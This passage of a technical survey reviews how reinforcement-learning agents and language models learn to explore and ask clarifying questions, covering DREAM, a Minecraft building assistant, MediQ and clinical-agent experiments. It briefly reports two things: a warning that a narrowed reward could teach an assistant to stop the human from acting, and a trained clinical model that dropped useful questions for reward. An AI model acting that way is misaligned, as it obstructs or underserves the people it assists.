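With ten candidates, trying one of them loses 0.9 on average and gains about 0.47 bits of information, so the ratio of squared loss to information is 1.7. Action 0 loses 0.85 and gains 3.3 bits, which lowers the ratio to 0.22, so the method takes action 0. With two candidates, the method tries one of them, because a failure identifies the winner just as well as action 0 would. Similarly, an assistant can make a booking instead of asking a question when a wrong booking is easy to correct.

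A clarifying question resembles action 0 because it never completes the task. If the assistant knew which flight the user wanted, its best action would always be to book it. An assistant using Thompson sampling picks an intent at random from its belief and acts as if it were true, so it would never ask. Thompson sampling and the upper-confidence-bound approach are not policy-gradient methods, and both keep track of what the agent doesn't know, yet they fail in the same way.

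The example is in one way easier to learn than asking a question. With ten candidates, action 0 gives an average reward of 0.15 and a random candidate only 0.10, so an agent that maximized only the next reward would choose action 0. A question gives no immediate reward and may carry a penalty.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, tested a version in which the informative action does reduce immediate reward. Of eleven arms, one gives a reward of 5, nine give 1, and the last gives a reward between 0.1 and 1 that identifies the best arm. On the first pull, the informative arm gives 0.55 on average and each of the others 1.4. Over the five pulls of an episode, an agent that starts with the informative arm can expect a total of 20.55, compared with 11 for one that tries the other arms in turn until it finds the best one.

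Wang and colleagues used A2C to train a neural network with memory, which learned to pull the informative arm once and then use the information. Thompson sampling and an upper-confidence-bound method did not do this. A policy gradient can succeed here because it credits the informative pull with all the reward that follows, even if that pull could never be the best final choice. But the conditions were favourable, with short episodes and a large gain. Training also began with a strong bonus for randomness, which Wang and colleagues gradually removed, so the network had plenty of chances to try the informative arm.

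Calculating the value of information one step ahead doesn't always solve the problem either. In another of Russo and Van Roy's examples, one action is known to succeed half the time. A second succeeds three times in four if it is good and one time in four if it is bad. If the agent initially thinks the probability that the second action is good is below 1/4, a single success cannot make that action look better than the known one. One trial therefore has no value by a one-step calculation, and the agent never tries the second action, even if several trials would have shown it to be better. An assistant that values each question separately, as some methods in a later section do, could similarly skip two questions that are useful only together.

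### From worst cases to pretrained models

None of these results shows that a language model will fail to learn to ask. Agarwal and Li's lower bounds apply to agents that start with no knowledge of problems built to be hard. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) notes that pretrained models have far more prior knowledge than traditional reinforcement learning policies. Once an assistant begins a question such as "7:10 or 10:40?", it can usually finish it sensibly without having to discover the words by choosing random tokens, so deciding to ask is closer to one choice than to a chain of hundreds.

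How likely a model is to ask before training begins still matters a great deal. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves, for a simplified class of language models, that exploration can be efficient only if the pretrained model already gives near-optimal responses enough probability. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested this by using supervised training to change how often models produced a target string, then rewarding them only for producing it. Versions of Qwen3-8B that initially produced the string 0.00 per cent of the time failed completely to learn it. In another task, models that had first been shown the correct derivation reached about 85 per cent exact matches, while the unmodified model stalled near 10 per cent.

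Many assistants probably fall between these extremes. The model trained by Li, Wu and Meng never asked in tests before training but learned to ask occasionally, so a measured rate of zero need not mean a probability of zero. The bound of Mei and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the size of that probability could matter. If the probability of the best action never falls below 5 per cent, 4,000 updates are enough to guarantee an expected reward within 0.1 of the best. If it falls to 0.1 per cent, the same guarantee takes 10 million. These figures are upper limits for a bandit with exact gradients, so real training could be much faster.

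Unlike most of these examples, a language model also shares its parameters across situations. Learning to ask about flights may make it more likely to ask about hotels, which would speed up learning. But the interference that Schaul and colleagues found could slow learning down.

The worst-case results become more relevant when a task needs several questions. Suppose an assistant must ask three separate questions to succeed, and asks each with a probability of 5 per cent. Only one rollout in 8,000 will contain all three, and each further question required makes successful rollouts twenty times rarer still. If each answer improves the result on its own, the assistant can learn the questions one at a time and avoid this exponential delay.

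## Experiments in grid worlds and Minecraft

Self-locking, Zou and colleagues' name for the loop between gathering information and learning to use it, also occurs in agents much simpler than language models. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) call it a "chicken-and-egg problem" in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* and demonstrate it in several small simulated worlds. To address it, they propose DREAM, an algorithm that trains the two skills separately.

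Their setting is meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many related problems so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Each trial consists of an unscored exploration episode followed by a scored exploitation episode. In their example, a robot cook enters an unfamiliar kitchen. Searching for the ingredients improves its reward only if it can already cook with them, but it can practise cooking only if it can find them. Early in training it does both badly, so even a thorough search leads to a poor meal, and the low reward makes a thorough search less likely next time.

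Many earlier methods train end-to-end, so the reward from the second episode is the only signal for what to do in the first.

### An action that reveals the answer

The simplest demonstration is a bandit with, say, eight actions. The agent takes one action in the exploration episode. One of the eight actions reveals which of eight problems the agent faces, and the other seven reveal nothing. The agent then takes one action in the exploitation episode, where only the winning action for that problem gives a reward of 1. Exploring carries no penalty here, whereas answering a clarifying question takes the user some effort.

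The learner in this example uses Q-learning. For each action, it keeps an estimate of the total reward that will follow, and it usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The end-to-end version sets the estimate for each first action to the estimated reward of the best second action after it. After an uninformative action, the agent can win one time in eight by always making the same choice. After the revealing action, it sees one of eight messages and must learn separately how to respond to each. The revealing action's estimate therefore starts out low, and the agent takes that action only when it acts at random. If it acts at random 10 per cent of the time, it takes the revealing action about once in 80 episodes.

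Liu and colleagues prove how large the resulting delay can be. In their general version, each episode consists of H steps with A actions to choose from at each. One sequence of H actions reveals the problem, and each of M problems has its own winning sequence. Ignoring constants, the number of trials needed before the agent reliably explores correctly is

- end-to-end: at least A²ᴴ × M × log(Aᴴ)
- DREAM: at most Aᴴ × log(Aᴴ)

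M equals Aᴴ in this construction, so the ratio is A²ᴴ. With eight actions, the ratio is 64 for one step, 4,096 for two and about 262,000 for three.

The end-to-end learner needs more trials because, for each problem, it must by chance take the revealing sequence and then the winning one in the same trial. With eight problems, eight actions and sequences one step long, this happens for a given problem in one trial out of 512, and it takes about 1,400 trials on average to happen for all eight. DREAM only has to learn which first action makes the problem predictable, which takes a few dozen trials.

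The proof assumes that both learners act completely at random during training, so the end-to-end learner is slow even though neither learner ever stops exploring. When Liu and colleagues let the learners favour the actions with higher estimates, DREAM became faster and the end-to-end learner slower.

### Training the two skills separately

DREAM relies on developers knowing which problem the agent faces during training, information the agent won't have later. It gives each training problem an identification number and converts it into an encoding, z. The exploitation policy receives z directly, so it can practise the task without waiting for good exploration. A penalty on the amount of information in z removes whatever this policy doesn't need. In the kitchen, the encoding would keep the locations of the ingredients but not the colour of the walls.

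A second policy learns to explore. Its reward for each step is

log q(z | history after the step) − log q(z | history before the step) − c

where q is the probability that a learned decoder gives to the correct encoding, and c is a small charge per step. A step earns reward as soon as it makes the encoding easier to predict, even if the exploitation policy is still incompetent. In a new problem, the decoder works out an encoding from what the exploration policy has seen and passes it to the exploitation policy.

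In the flight example, the assistant would practise bookings with the user's choice written into the request, and would be rewarded separately for questions whose replies make that choice predictable, so questions would earn credit from the start. Liu and colleagues prove that the two objectives together still lead to the highest possible final reward, provided the exploration episode is long enough and the networks are flexible enough. Because z contains only what the task requires, DREAM avoids the fault of the shop in the previous section, which hid a customer's favourite product to learn the rest of the ranking. But the free exploration episode removes a decision that an assistant has to make, which is whether a particular question is worth the user's trouble. DREAM doesn't work this out, because the developers choose the charge c.

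### Buses, fridges and a sign

In one of the larger experiments, an agent in a grid world has 20 steps to reach one of four goals. It loses 0.1 per step and gains 1 on arrival. Four coloured buses each stop near a different goal, but their destinations change from problem to problem. In one version, grey buses go to places that are never useful. In another, a map shows where all the coloured buses go.

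After a million training steps, DREAM explored optimally in both versions. It rode three of the coloured buses and inferred where the fourth went, or it visited the map. Two end-to-end methods scored the same as an agent that doesn't explore. They rarely tried the buses or the map before walking to the goal. A third, VariBAD, which learns a model of the environment to help it infer the problem, reached the same poor score after about three million steps. Liu and colleagues also calculated the best score Thompson sampling could achieve. That score was below optimal because a Thompson sampling agent guesses the problem and acts on the guess, so it rides only the bus it needs for its current goal and never reads the map.

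Removing the penalty on the encoding confirmed that it keeps DREAM from exploring distractions. In the version with grey buses, DREAM without the penalty spent its exploration riding them and ran out of time for the useful buses. Its score stayed about the same in the other tasks, which had no such distractions.

Two other tasks gave similar results. In a cooking task, the best end-to-end method opened the fridges only some of the time, and its return was 3.8 times lower than DREAM's. In a three-dimensional world, the agent had to walk round a barrier to read a sign naming a colour, then pick up an object of that colour. The reward was 1 for a right choice and −1 for a wrong one. The end-to-end agents never learned to read the sign. They also avoided all the objects, which is the better policy for an agent that hasn't read the sign, because guessing among three colours gives an average reward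 of −1/3.

All the learned methods in these experiments, including DREAM, used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. The experiments therefore show how hard it is to learn exploration and exploitation together, but they don't measure how much this difficulty affects policy-gradient training. Policy gradients could do better because they lower an action's probability gradually, whereas Q-learning rarely chooses an action once its estimated value falls below another's. But they could also do worse, because PPO and GRPO learn mainly from recent rollouts, whereas deep Q-learning stores old episodes and can learn repeatedly from a rare informative one.

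### Building a house from a hidden plan

Laidlaw and colleagues tested PPO, a policy-gradient method, on a much larger problem. In their Minecraft Building Assistance Game, a human and an assistant build a house together, but only the human can see the plan. The building space is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. At each step the assistant can do nothing, move, place a block or break one. A change by either player gets a reward of 1 if it brings the structure closer to the plan and −1 if it takes it further away. The assistant has to infer the plan from what the human does. For example, if the human marks out the edge of a foundation, the assistant can dig out the rest.

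A neural network trained to imitate people played the human in this comparison. The table shows results over 1,000 episodes with houses the assistants had not seen in training. The second, third and fourth versions of PPO each add a change to the previous version.

| Assistant | Share of the house built by the assistant | Blocks the simulated human placed or broke |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 |
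| PPO with memory | 0.0% | 203 |
| PPO without memory | 2.2% | 200 |
| Also rewarded only for its own actions | 3.5% | 200 |
| Also trained directly on which block types to place | 7.2% | 191 |
| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 |
| AssistanceZero without search in testing | 27.3% | 158 |

When Laidlaw and colleagues used PPO to train the player who could see the plan, that player completed 99 per cent of a house within ten minutes of play. PPO failed only when the player could not see the plan and had to work out what to build.

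### Why PPO learned to do almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the failure to noisy rewards, which have several sources. The assistant shares its reward with the human, so the total depends heavily on actions the assistant doesn't control. A block that was likely to be right can still turn out to be wrong, and an episode lasts up to 1,500 steps. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing and breaking blocks tends to lower the reward. PPO learns this first, and the assistant ends up building little or nothing.

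The pattern is accurate at that stage. Placing a block has a positive immediate value only if it is more likely to bring the house closer to the plan than further from it, and an untrained assistant can't choose blocks that well. The two-parameter assistant was in the same position when it used replies too poorly for asking to be worthwhile.

The reward also undervalues tentative blocks. Suppose the assistant puts a block where the plan has air, and the human breaks it. The assistant's move loses 1 and the human's correction gains 1, so the total reward is unchanged apart from the human's lost turn, and the assistant has learned something about the plan. But PPO used a discount factor of 0.95 per step, so a correction 20 steps later makes up for only 0.36 of the loss. The versions of PPO that received reward only for their own actions got no credit for the correction at all. Restricting the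 reward this way reduced the noise and slightly improved the results, but it also removed any credit for helping the human to act well. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it could even teach an assistant to stop the human from acting. AssistanceZero had the same discount factor, so discounting can't be the whole explanation for PPO's failure.

Encouraging random behaviour wasn't enough either. PPO training started with a large bonus for randomness, which shrank over the first two million steps. In the detailed comparison by Laidlaw and colleagues, the assistant built more than 1 per cent of the house in only two of the 21 reported combinations of settings. Removing the bonus from one of those two lowered its score from 2.8 to −14.4 per cent, meaning the assistant did more damage than building.

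### What AssistanceZero adds

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The search requires a way to determine the result of each move and how good that result is. In the Minecraft game, these depend on the human's next action and on the hidden plan, so AssistanceZero trains its network to predict both. For every location, the network estimates the probability of each type of block that the plan might contain there.

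Before each move in training, the algorithm runs 100 simulations:

1. It chooses an assistant action that looks promising or that it has rarely tried in the search.
2. It samples a human response from the network's predictions.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the plans that the network considers possible after that response.
4. It continues until it reaches a situation it has not yet searched, and uses the network's estimate of the reward still to come.

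The algorithm then trains the network to choose the actions that the search favoured.

This avoids much of PPO's difficulty. The network learns to predict the plan by comparing its predictions with the real one, which the developers have during training, so it improves even in episodes where the assistant builds nothing. The search then scores a block by its expected reward under those predictions, so one unlucky outcome matters less. The search can also count the value of the human's reaction to a tentative block, because the predicted plan changes after each simulated response. Laidlaw and colleagues did not measure how often the assistant placed blocks to prompt such a reaction.

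Turning search off during testing made no significant difference, so the trained network could help without planning at each step. Search had mattered during training because it produced better examples to learn from. PPO's poor results are therefore unlikely to mean that this kind of network can't represent a helpful policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested AssistanceZero with real people. Sixteen participants built the same house five times, once for practice and then once under each of four conditions, in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Several of its strengths depended on interpreting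 human behaviour, and participants were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. The study did not include a PPO assistant.

### How much of the gain came from planning

The comparison with PPO doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because AssistanceZero also learned to predict the plan and the human's actions. It also reused stored episodes, and its training settings allowed about 8.2 million steps of play, compared with 4.9 million for PPO.

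In an experiment that partly separates these factors, Laidlaw and colleagues also trained PPO's network to predict the plan. Adding this task to the best version of PPO lowered the assistant's share of the building from 7.2 to 2.8 per cent, so learning to predict the plan was not enough by itself. But PPO still had to discover by trial and error how to act on what its network had learned, and none of the experiments gave it AssistanceZero's finished predictions as an input. Those predictions might not have been enough either, since the simulated robot in the previous section failed even with exactly correct beliefs until it received an exploration bonus.

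Removing memory cut AssistanceZero's share from 25.2 per cent to about zero, as one would expect when the assistant has to infer the plan from the human's past actions. PPO did slightly better without memory, apparently because it never learned to use the history of the game, so having memory only made training harder.

The Minecraft assistant also has no way to ask a question. It can't find out how tall the walls should be except by watching or by building something and seeing whether the human objects. The results are good evidence that PPO can fail to learn tentative moves and to act on inferred intentions, but they don't show directly that it undervalues questions. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating chat messages as actions in a similar game, and expect that this would reward clarifying questions. (A later section covers language-model assistants that choose questions by planning.)

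### Where learning without planning succeeds

Agents trained with policy gradients have also learned to explore well. In *RL²* (2016), Duan, Schulman and colleagues trained a neural network with memory using TRPO, a policy-gradient method that preceded PPO. The network keeps its memory through several episodes of the same problem, and training maximizes the total reward over all of them. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this objective makes early exploration worthwhile without a separate reward for it.

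On bandits with 10 arms and 100 pulls, the trained network earned 83.5 on average. The Gittins index, a method optimal for a closely related version of the problem, earned 82.8, and random choice earned 49.9. On the hardest setting, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned only 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, and it performed as well as the index. Since the network could represent the better strategy, they concluded that the reinforcement learning algorithm was the bottleneck. AssistanceZero's results without search suggest that the algorithm was also the bottleneck for the Minecraft assistant. Part of the gap on the hardest bandits may have come from discounting, since at Duan and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99 a reward 500 pulls away has less than 1 per cent of its full weight.

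Duan and colleagues also trained an agent to find a target in a maze, with two attempts at each maze. In the best run, successful searches took 52 steps on the first attempt and 39 on the second, so the agent had learned to remember what it found. It sometimes forgot and searched again, and results varied greatly between runs.

The previous section described how Wang and colleagues trained an agent to pull a low-reward arm that revealed the best one. They also trained agents to choose between two unfamiliar pictures, one of which always gave a reward of 1 and the other a reward of −1. The first choice had to be a guess, but after seeing its result, a successful agent chose correctly for the rest of the episode. With the best settings, 43 per cent of runs reached top performance using a two-layer memory, and 26 per cent using a single layer. The first guess is right half the time, so training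 doesn't penalise this tentative move on average.

Training without planning can produce behaviour that resembles planning. In another of Wang and colleagues' tasks, a first choice usually led to one place and occasionally to another, and only one of them gave good rewards. When a rare transition led to a reward, the trained agent tended to change its first choice, as an agent that understood the transitions would. An agent that repeated rewarded choices would have kept the same first choice. Wang and colleagues caution that this pattern could have other explanations.

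Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, found that their model-free agents with memory did better than specialized methods in 18 of 21 environments. Careful implementation mattered a great deal. For example, giving the agent its previous rewards as an input raised its return by up to 30 per cent. They trained the agents with TD3 and SAC, which learn from stored episodes through a learned estimate of each action's value, rather than with PPO or GRPO. Their agents outperformed earlier PPO and A2C versions on the tasks where they compared them. Laidlaw and colleagues cite this work as a reason to expect model-free learning to handle hidden information, but they trained their Minecraft assistant with PPO, and it is still unknown whether TD3 or SAC would have done better.

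### What the successful tasks have in common

In many of the tasks where these agents succeed, the agent gets information just by doing the task. Partially observable benchmarks often hide part of the agent's surroundings or add noise to what it sees, so it mainly has to remember and combine its observations. Pulling an arm of an ordinary bandit both earns a reward and shows how good that arm is. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about standard meta-learning benchmarks. In some of these, a simulated animal must discover how fast it should run. The best way to explore is to try one speed after another, so the agent doesn't need a separate skill for finding things out.

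Harder tasks require the agent to give up reward first. According to *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023), training suppresses exploration when exploring sacrifices immediate reward and leads to more reward later only if the agent reliably uses what it found. Norman and Clune tested this on bandits in which the first arm always gave more reward than the average arm but less than the best. RL² earned 56.1, and Thompson sampling, which needs no training, earned 123.3. In two of their three types of task, they also tried a version in which exploring required no sacrifice, and the methods that had failed improved significantly. This is the most direct evidence that the immediate sacrifice is part of the cause.

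Norman and Clune's own method, First-Explore, earned 127.7 on the same bandits. It trains one policy to earn reward and another to explore, and scores the exploring policy only by how well the first policy does afterwards. After training, it runs the exploring policy for a fixed number of episodes and then switches to the reward-earning one. Norman and Clune found that the ordinary methods did not recover with longer training, whereas the two-parameter assistant always recovered eventually under exact gradients.

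Wang and colleagues' informative arm fits this account, even though pulling it also sacrifices immediate reward, because the agent needs little skill at using the hint to make up the loss. The first pull yields 0.85 less on average than trying another arm at random. Each later pull that follows the hint yields 5, compared with an average of 1.4 for a random choice among the other arms. Even with the discount factor of 0.8 that Wang and colleagues used, the agent makes up the loss once it follows the hint 10 per cent of the time on its four remaining pulls and otherwise chooses at random. An agent can reach that level almost by chance, and from then on the policy gradient favours both the informative pull and better use of the hint.

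The sign in the three-dimensional world is much harder to benefit from. An agent that reads it and then picks up an object must choose correctly more than half the time to do better than staying away, but a random choice is right only a third of the time. In Minecraft, the assistant must predict a plan well enough that the blocks it places are right more often than harmful, and there are far more ways to be wrong. The two-flight assistant can be close to either extreme, depending on how much a question burdens the user.

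## Language models trained on final outcomes

A pretrained language model can already write a sensible question and understand a plain reply, skills that the agents in Minecraft and the grid worlds had to learn from scratch. It still has to learn whether to ask, what to ask, and how to use the reply. Most experiments that reward only the final outcome require the model to learn only some of these, and their results differ largely because they don't all require the same ones.

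The agents in Zou and colleagues' experiments must alternate between asking a question and writing down their updated beliefs, so the experiments can't show whether training makes a model ask less often. A "self-locked" agent, in their sense, keeps asking questions, but it gets little information from them and updates its beliefs poorly in response to the replies.

### Films, patients and faulty equipment

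In the preference-estimation task, the agent sees a list of films, each with scores on several attributes, and must estimate how much a user cares about each attribute. It starts with a weight of 0.5 for every attribute. To ask a question, it picks two films and two or three attributes, and a simple program simulating the user returns whether the first film is better on those attributes alone. The agent then writes a new list of weights. After at most ten turns, it gets a reward of 1 if its weights have moved closer to the user's by more than a small margin, and 0 otherwise. In another version, each comparison covers all the attributes, and the reward increases with the size of the improvement.

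Zou and colleagues count a question as informative if each film beats the other on at least one of the chosen attributes. If one film is funnier and the other faster-paced, the reply helps show which attribute matters more to this user. If one film is both funnier and faster-paced, no user would prefer the other, so the reply reveals nothing. They measure belief updating separately, by how much closer each new list of weights is to the user's true weights.

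In MediQ, a similar medical benchmark, the agent reads a short description of a patient and a question with four possible answers. It questions the patient, played by the language model Qwen2.5-14B, and rates its support for each answer after every reply. Zou and colleagues score a question by the number of new clinical facts it brings out, and an update by how much it increases the right answer's lead over the highest-rated wrong answer. The count of facts is closer to information gain than to value of information, because a fact counts even if it has no bearing on the diagnosis. In FloDial, a third set of tasks, the agent must find a fault in a computer or other device by asking yes-or-no questions.

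The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 200 PPO updates and a reward only at the end of each episode. Training used no discounting and passed the final reward back to every turn at full strength, so a question did not lose credit just because the reward came later.

### Higher rewards without better questions

In both the preference task and MediQ, the reward rose during training and belief updating improved a little, while the informativeness of the questions levelled off or fell. In the preference task with three attributes per question, the trained Qwen model ended with an informativeness score of 0.049. With the remedy Zou and colleagues propose, the same model scored 0.834, so it could ask much better questions. GPT-5 graded the questions against a written rubric and gave less extreme scores, 0.177 without the remedy and 0.669 with it.

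To find out why the questions failed to improve, Zou and colleagues kept an agent's questions and the replies fixed and varied only the method of updating beliefs from those replies. When the agent updated its own beliefs, asking more informative questions was only weakly correlated with a higher reward. The correlation was much stronger when a hand-written rule or a more capable language model updated the beliefs instead. The questions therefore produced useful information, but the agent failed to use much of it, and the final reward was a weak training signal for which questions were good.

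They also tested how much a trained agent depends on the MediQ patient's replies by replacing them all with "Unknown". The scores are percentages of correct diagnoses, and random guessing would score 25.

| | Normal replies | Every reply "Unknown" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 |
| After training | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that training made the agent rely less on what it was told. The agent also stuck more to its first judgement, with a measure of belief consistency rising from 78.7 to 92.8. But another reason for the smaller loss is that the trained agent made fewer mistakes even without replies, which left fewer for the replies to correct. Replies corrected about 15 per cent of the mistakes the agent would otherwise have made before training, and about 12 per cent after. By this measure, the agent became much better at diagnosing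 from the initial description but no better at using replies, which is a weaker claim than that it learned to ignore them.

The 61.00 also differs, without explanation, from the paper's main results, which give Qwen a score of 50.50 on MediQ after plain PPO. The closest score is the 61.25 that Qwen achieved with the remedy. Zou and colleagues attribute the 61.00 to ordinary outcome training, and it may come from a different checkpoint or evaluation. If it came from a model trained with the remedy, the test would provide little evidence about plain PPO.

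### A proof of slow escape

Zou and colleagues also prove a theorem about the loop between the two skills. They measure the quality of an agent's questions by I, which is how much the probability of the truth would rise, on average, if a perfect Bayesian reasoner read the replies. They measure belief updating by C, the total of all the upward steps in the agent's own probability of the truth. An agent is in the locked region if both are below small thresholds. Leaving out terms that vanish for small steps, one policy-gradient step of size η can improve them by at most

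- questions: η × α × C
- belief updating: η × (β₁ × I + β₂ × C)

where α, β₁ and β₂ are constants. If the agent absorbs almost nothing from replies, the first limit is close to zero, so the quality of its questions can hardly improve. If its questions are also poor, belief updating can hardly improve either.

These limits imply a minimum number of steps in the locked region, roughly

(1/(ηm)) × log(ε/I₀)

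where I₀ is the initial quality of the questions, ε is the threshold for leaving, and m is the larger of α and β₁ + β₂. Because of the logarithm, the minimum grows slowly as the starting point gets worse. Suppose ηm is 0.01. An agent that starts at a hundredth of the threshold needs at least 460 steps to leave, and one that starts at a thousandth needs at least 690. The limits allow both skills to grow exponentially, and nothing in the theorem prevents an agent from leaving soon after the minimum. It also sets no maximum, so an agent might stay far longer. Zou and colleagues infer from the theorem that recovery is unlikely in practice without intervention, but what they prove is only a minimum delay.

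The proof assumes that each user always gives the same reply to the same question, and that the expected reward rises smoothly with the agent's final belief in the truth. It also assumes limits on how much an agent can absorb from one reply and on how much more information any one belief can make available. The most doubtful assumption is that an agent's bad updates do the same harm on average whatever it asked. A confusing question could easily mislead an agent more than a clear one. The final reward would then favour clear questions even for an agent that learned nothing from the replies, and the first limit could fail.

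The theorem also assumes that training updates the two skills separately. In a language model, they share parameters, so learning to read replies could directly improve or worsen the questions.

Plain PPO sometimes escaped self-locking. It raised Llama's score from 3.1 to 55.2 when every comparison had eight attributes, but on the same kind of task with six attributes, the score stayed at about 6. GRPO did not reliably prevent self-locking, though Zou and colleagues ran it with only three rollouts per prompt and 100 updates.

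### Moving credit within a rollout

Their remedy, AReW, keeps the final reward and changes how much of the credit each step receives. It labels each question and each belief update as good or bad. A question is usually good if the reply contains new evidence, and bad if the user can't answer it or has answered it before. An update is usually good if it moves the agent's belief towards the truth, which the developers know during training. AReW then adds a correction to each step's advantage:

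A + λu

Here λ sets the strength of the correction. For a good step, u is 1 divided by the number of good steps in the rollout, and for a bad step it is −1 divided by the number of bad ones. If one of four questions was informative, its advantage rises by λ and the advantage of each of the others falls by λ/3. The corrections sum to zero, so AReW moves credit between steps without changing the rollout's total advantage. If all the steps have the same label, AReW changes nothing.

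Each group of three numbers in the table gives the score before training, after plain PPO, and after PPO with AReW. AReW here uses labels for both questions and belief updates.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences, two attributes per question | 15.0 / 24.0 / 49.3 | 18.0 / 27.3 / 54.7 |
| Preferences, three attributes per question | 10.0 / 18.3 / 80.3 | 12.3 / 11.0 / 77.7 |
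| Preferences, all eight attributes | 2.7 / 30.5 / 47.9 | 3.1 / 55.2 / 61.3 |
| Preferences, all six attributes | 4.2 / 32.0 / 44.5 | 5.7 / 6.0 / 54.7 |
| MediQ | 39.0 / 50.5 / 61.3 | 35.3 / 63.5 / 70.8 |
| FloDial, easy | 24.3 / 37.3 / 41.0 | 24.3 / 24.3 / 44.3 |
| FloDial, hard | 13.3 / 21.3 / 42.3 | 17.3 / 31.0 / 49.0 |

Zou and colleagues also tried AReW with labels for questions only, which makes 28 comparisons with plain PPO. They report notable improvements in 27, and the smallest gain was 0.4 points. In the preference task with three attributes per question, labelling only the questions raised Qwen's score from 18.3 to 32.0, and labelling the updates as well raised it to 80.3. Llama reached 73.0 with only the questions labelled. Llama apparently used replies well once its questions were informative, while Qwen needed help both with asking informative questions and with using the replies.

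They tested how accurate the labels have to be by reversing each one with a fixed probability. At 50 per cent, the labels are random and contain no information.

| Share of labels reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | Plain PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, three attributes per question | 80.3 | 40.0 | 65.0 | 31.3 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 18.3 |
| FloDial, hard | 36.0 | 30.3 | 29.0 | 27.6 | 30.6 | 23.3 | 21.3 |

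The FloDial row starts at 36.0, not 42.3, because it uses the score with labels for questions only. Zou and colleagues describe the decline as gradual, but on the preference task the score halves when 10 per cent of the labels are reversed, then recovers to 65.0 at 20 per cent. Random labels also beat plain PPO by 12 points on that task. By their own analysis, labels that are right half the time should give no first-order benefit, so the 12-point difference may be chance, or random corrections may help by making the agent try more varied questions. The 62-point gain from correct labels is too large to dismiss as noise, but some of the smaller gains in the main results could be noise.

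The gains show that a model of this size can learn both skills while the final reward stays the same, which suggests that the reward isn't the whole problem. But AReW also uses labels for which steps were good, information that the final reward doesn't contain. Using the same labels as extra reward worked nearly as well when they were accurate, scoring 73.7 on the three-attribute task. With a fifth of the labels reversed, that version scored 32.3, compared with 65.0 for AReW.

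More capable models may start outside the locked region on some tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, scored 74.7 on MediQ without further training, higher than any of the trained models. It scored only 21.2 on the three-attribute preference task.

### When the model can stop asking

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, let the model decide when to stop asking questions. They trained MedGemma-4B, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, on simulated patients. At each turn, the model either asks whether the patient has a particular finding or commits to an action, which ends the case. The final reward is a score for that action given the patient's hidden condition, minus 0.03 for each question asked. Murphy and Saenz set every probability in the simulator, so they can calculate the best possible policy exactly.

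In the diagnosis task, that policy asks 3.9 questions on average and earns 0.161 more than always taking the best single action without asking. The penalties for its questions total about 0.12, so the questions must increase the reward from its final decisions by about 0.28. The untrained model asked 2.5 questions on average. After GRPO with only the final reward, the average over three training runs fell to 1.8 questions, although the reward rose from 0.251 to 0.285. In one emergency, the best policy asks four questions, starts emergency treatment and earns 0.83. The trained model most often asked one question and admitted the patient, which earned 0.17.

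By contrast, the model that Li, Wu and Meng trained went from never asking to asking occasionally. Outcome training can therefore raise or lower how often a model asks, and the model can end up asking rarely either way.

Each question reduces the reward by a known amount, so the change in reward can be split into the penalty avoided by asking fewer questions and the reward gained or lost through the model's decisions. The second task in the table is choosing a dose of an anticoagulant, where too little risks a clot and too much risks bleeding.

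| Task | Questions per case, before and after | Change in reward | Saved on questions | Due to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 2.5 → 1.8 | +0.034 | +0.020 | +0.014 |
| Anticoagulant dose | 2.8 → 1.4 | +0.010 | +0.041 | −0.031 |

In the dosing task, the model's decisions became worse and its reward still rose. It gave up about 1.4 questions per case, and its decisions lost 0.031, or roughly 0.023 per question. That is less than the 0.03 each question cost, so dropping them paid. The best policy asks about as many questions as the untrained model did, and each one improves its decisions by an average of 0.057. This is the gap between the value of information and the value under the current policy, with the cost of a question falling in between. (The calculation is rough. It comes from a single training run, and if training also improved the model's judgement in other ways, the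 dropped questions were worth more than 0.023.)

Murphy and Saenz then added a dense reward, given during training for each question that reduces uncertainty about the patient's condition. They left this reward out when testing. In the diagnosis task, the model averaged 2.1 questions and a reward of 0.313. Its decisions improved by about 0.049 over the untrained model's, compared with 0.014 under the final reward alone. The clearest gain was on the 35 patients of moderate risk. For 67 per cent of them, at least one of twelve attempts came within 0.03 of the best policy's reward, up from 38 per cent. The difference in average reward is less certain because the ranges across the three runs overlap.

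Training a model to ask more questions did not always teach it to benefit from them. In the dosing task, a moderate dense reward brought the number of questions back to 2.7, almost the same as under the best policy, but the model earned slightly less than it had before training.

A variant inspired by DREAM, which trains asking and deciding separately, asked 5.0 questions per diagnosis by the end of training, more than the best policy. Midway through training it handled emergencies better than the other versions, but it later lost that advantage. Only two of the 60 test patients were emergencies, so the test cannot precisely measure either this variant's success or the failures of outcome-only training on such cases.

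### When the model has to ask

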